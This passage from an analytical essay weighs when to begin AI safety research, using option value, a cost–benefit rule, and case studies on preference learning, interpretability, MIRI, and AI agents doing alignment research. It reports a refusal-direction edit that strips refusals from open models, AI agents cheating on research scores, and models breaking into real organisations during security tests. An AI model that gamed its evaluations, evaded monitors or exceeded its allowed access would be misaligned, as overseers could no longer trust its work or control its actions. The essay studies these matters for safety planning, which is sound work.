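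He was rightly hesitant to take either result at face value. Most of the medians came from only five people, and combining the most extreme answers in the first model gives results from about 0.1 to about 150. The models are more useful for showing that a low probability of early AGI is not reason enough to ignore the possibility.

His "soon" now means by 2035. If AGI were equally likely in the two periods and the other estimates still held, work on the soon case would be 15 times as valuable in the first model and 3 times as valuable in the second. The other estimates have surely changed, because far more people work on AI safety than in 2015, but the change in probability alone would reverse the second model's result.

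Cotton-Barratt also thought the fear of looking silly discouraged people from working on early AGI more than it should. If someone spends twenty years preparing for a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening, it probably won't happen, and afterwards it may seem obvious that it never could have. Few people will thank her, even if she was right to prepare.

### The value of keeping a choice open

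Economists have a more general argument for waiting. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. A council that postpones a dam can still build it later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a research programme costs $100 million and has an even chance of suiting the eventual design of AGI. If it does, the results are worth $300 million. Starting now is worth on average

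0.5 × 300 − 100 = $50 million.

If the government waits a year and learns the design in the meantime, it will pay only for a programme that suits it, so waiting is worth

0.5 × (300 − 100) = $100 million.

But if there is a one in three chance that the delay makes the results too late to use, waiting is worth only

0.5 × (⅔ × 300 − 100) = $50 million,

and its advantage has disappeared.

Waiting is therefore useful only if the information arrives in time. Ord thinks that is very unlikely with AI, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen, when only crude responses will be possible. Some of the information also won't arrive unless someone does the research. A small programme that shows which safety methods work on several designs may be worth doing even if most of the methods fail.

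Early work can also create options. The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposes an "off switch" for governments that are not ready to stop AI development. The switch would consist of the laws and technical systems needed to shut down a dangerous project if they later decided to. A government advised by sceptics could build one without accepting that it will ever need to use it. Keeping options open is therefore as good a reason to prepare for irreversible restrictions as it is to delay them.

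### A rule for when to start

These considerations fit into a simple rule. Start now if

E × s × q > w.

E is the expected loss from the danger, its probability multiplied by its size, as in the earlier insurance example. s is the share of that loss that early work would remove, q is the chance that the warning time will be shorter than the preparation time, and w is the cost of early work that turns out to be useless. The rule includes q because, if the warning is long enough, people can do the same work after the trigger and lose nothing by waiting.

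All the figures that follow are invented. A 10% chance of a $100 trillion loss makes E equal to $10 trillion. If early research would remove 1% of the risk, and there is a 10% chance that the warning will be too short, the expected gain is

$10 trillion × 1% × 10% = $10 billion.

If $800 million of the research will be useless, starting now is clearly right. A sceptic might think that the research would remove only 0.01% of the risk and that the chance of too short a warning is 1%. Her expected gain is

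$10 trillion × 0.01% × 1% = $10 million,

so she should wait.

She could change her mind if somebody convinced her either that the warning will certainly be too short or that the research would remove 1% of the risk. Either belief would raise her expected gain to $1 billion. Whether the research works matters as much as when AGI will arrive, although public argument about AI is mostly about the arrival date.

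The rule doesn't include the date of AGI, but the date affects some of its quantities. The further away AGI is, the more likely today's research is to suit the wrong design, which lowers s and raises w. A near date doesn't justify research that would fail anyway, so someone who expects AGI in three years but thinks safety research is hopeless has no reason to fund it.

The rule also gives different answers for the three kinds of countermeasure.

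| Countermeasure | Share of risk removed | Chance that the warning is too short | Expected gain | Cost wasted | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on unsolved problems | 1% | 10% | $10 billion | $0.8 billion | Start |
| Preparation, such as securing hospital computers | 0.5% | 10% | $5 billion | $2 billion | Start |
| Restriction: a one-year pause on the largest training runs | 5% | 2% | $10 billion | $500 billion | Wait |

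The preparation might cost $20 billion in total, but most of that isn't wasted, because hospitals have to deal with ordinary criminals too. The pause is unlikely to come too late, because a company can stop a training run quickly. Katja Grace would dispute that row. If a pause removed 20% of the risk, and there were a 50% chance that governments could not agree on one in time after a warning, the gain would be $1 trillion and the pause should start now.

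With so much at stake, the rule justifies almost any project whose supporters claim it removes 0.1% of the risk, and nobody can measure so small a share directly. The rule also leaves out any harm the research does, such as speeding up AI progress. The best check on these claims is what happened to safety research begun before today's systems existed.

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They wanted to train a system to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a good backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one each time. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score R that predicted those choices:

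chance that a person prefers A to B = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the chance that the person prefers A is about 73%. The robot then practised whatever raised its score. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

Christiano and Leike could not have designed the method for ChatGPT, because Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, in the same month. The method still worked on LLMs with few changes, since a person can compare two answers as easily as two backflips. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner note in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). Many developers now use a simpler version, direct preference optimisation,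 which learns from the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model.

This is a strong counterexample to the claim that safety work needs the final design. It is less clear how much risk the method removed. It makes chatbots more polite and more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but it rewards what people approve of, so a model can learn to flatter them. It also helped make LLMs a popular product, which brought in money to build stronger ones. Someone who thinks the commercial race is the main danger could reasonably give this research a negative s.

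### Reading a network

Interpretability, the study of what a network computes, has a more mixed record. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described parts of an image-recognition network that detected curves or dogs' heads. These findings are of little use for studying a chatbot, but the approach carried over to language models. In the Othello experiment described earlier, for example, researchers changed a pattern of internal activity and checked whether the model's moves changed with it.

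Andy Arditi and colleagues did this with refusals in 2024. They gave 13 open chat models harmful and harmless requests, recorded the models' internal activity as lists of numbers, and calculated

refusal direction = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests.

Removing the part of the activity along this direction made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. Developers can use such edits to make a model harder to trick. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can also use them to remove its refusals, so this research too can increase some risks.

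Interpretability research has not yet produced what safety researchers most want from it, a reliable way to tell whether a capable model has dangerous aims. By the rule, less of this work has been wasted than a sceptic in 2017 might have predicted, but its value for preventing a catastrophe is still mostly unproven.

### What MIRI set aside

MIRI tried something closer to what LeCun thinks impossible. From 2017 its leaders worked mainly on new foundations for AI that people could align. These would not have relied on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or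 the theory.

The failure supports LeCun's principle, since the team was looking for the basis of a machine nobody else was building. MIRI also kept most of the research private, so other people couldn't check it or build on it. But the waste was small. In 2020 MIRI spent just over $7.4 million on everything it did, including moving staff during the pandemic. That is less than 1% of the $800 million in the invented example.

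Agent foundations is a separate programme that studies the mathematics of idealised decision-makers, including how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. It had been MIRI's focus from 2013. MIRI (2024) announced in June that the team would leave to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

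Premise 5 implies that the programme began too early, but its sponsors complained that it would finish too late. They had said something similar about the 2017 project, which they gave up partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon they thought AGI might come. If a theory needs thirty years, people who want it by 2040 have to start in 2010, when the design is even less clear. MIRI's leaders drew a different conclusion and now give priority to an international agreement to halt development. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes a halt long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward", which would presumably require research during the halt.

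Some people disagreed that the work was hopeless. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in the strategy update because she thought research was MIRI's greater strength and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce safety standards. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he was going back to the research although he had not yet found anyone to pay for it. A reader of the strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, too few to show that it can't be solved.

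A handful of programmes is too few to estimate a success rate, and people remember the successes better. Still, methods developed on one neural network design can plausibly carry over to another. Preference learning and interpretability both began with existing neural networks and still worked after a large change in design. In a project summary published in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016), Cotton-Barratt wrote that he did not expect superintelligent systems to use the architectures of the day. The architecture did change, but preference learning still worked. LeCun's JEPA systems are also neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so today's methods have a fair chance of working on them too. The chance would be much lower for a machine built on some other principle.

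### Leaving the research to AI

In a newer version of premise 5, safety research is useful, but AI will soon do it better. If a machine can do ten years of human research in a month, ten years of work by people beforehand will save only a month. Ord's point about better tools applies especially strongly here.

The best evidence for this argument is the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, who worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in smaller models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score and tried again. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

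On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five tests. Improving on one test was not enough, because a zero on any test makes the mean zero.

The best methods improved results on all ten faults in a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours developing methods for seven of the faults. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, according to Anthropic. An agent cost about $4 an hour to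 run, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours at $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the human researchers, who submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The fixes may also have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. All ten models scored lower on this, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check was too crude to detect drops much smaller than these.

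In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. People who would leave the research to AI expect models to help align stronger ones, and this experiment is closer to that, but it is a single case.

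The agents relied heavily on earlier human research. For power-seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, which descends from the backflip experiment. For jailbreaks, they combined extra training with edits to the refusal direction. For flattery, 98% of their methods followed an approach that people had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' initial literature review in one test, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. This was a single comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If people had waited for AI to do the research, these agents would have had far less to work with.

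Timing is another difficulty. AI that can do safety research can probably also speed up the rest of AI research, so the help may arrive just as the warning time shrinks. Suppose that a safety problem would take people ten years, that AI works five times as fast, and that it becomes able to do so one year before the danger. If people leave everything to AI, it will need

10 ÷ 5 = 2 years

and finish a year late. If they do five years' worth of the work beforehand, it will need

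(10 − 5) ÷ 5 = 1 year

and finish just in time. If AI works fifty times as fast, it can do all ten years' work in about ten weeks, and the early research hardly matters. The case for leaving research to AI therefore depends on an extreme speed-up in safety research in particular. Chen and colleagues warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because the worst faults may appear only in tasks that last for days, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

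People also have to know whether the AI's research is right. The ten faults were well suited to AI research because public tests for them already existed. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that agents had also beaten people at a less settled problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. But when nobody can score the answer, an agent may produce something that only looks correct. Even with scores and monitors, 39 of the 1,601 methods in the August study involved cheating. Most of the cheats were harmless attempts to get a luckier score by rerunning the same method, and none produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. A more capable agent might cheat in ways that its monitors miss.

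Good tests are also hard to build. After its models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a model will break them. If AI can soon produce training methods for a few dollars an hour, people who want to leave the research to it should first fund more tests like this one, because AI can't fix a fault that nobody knows how to measure.
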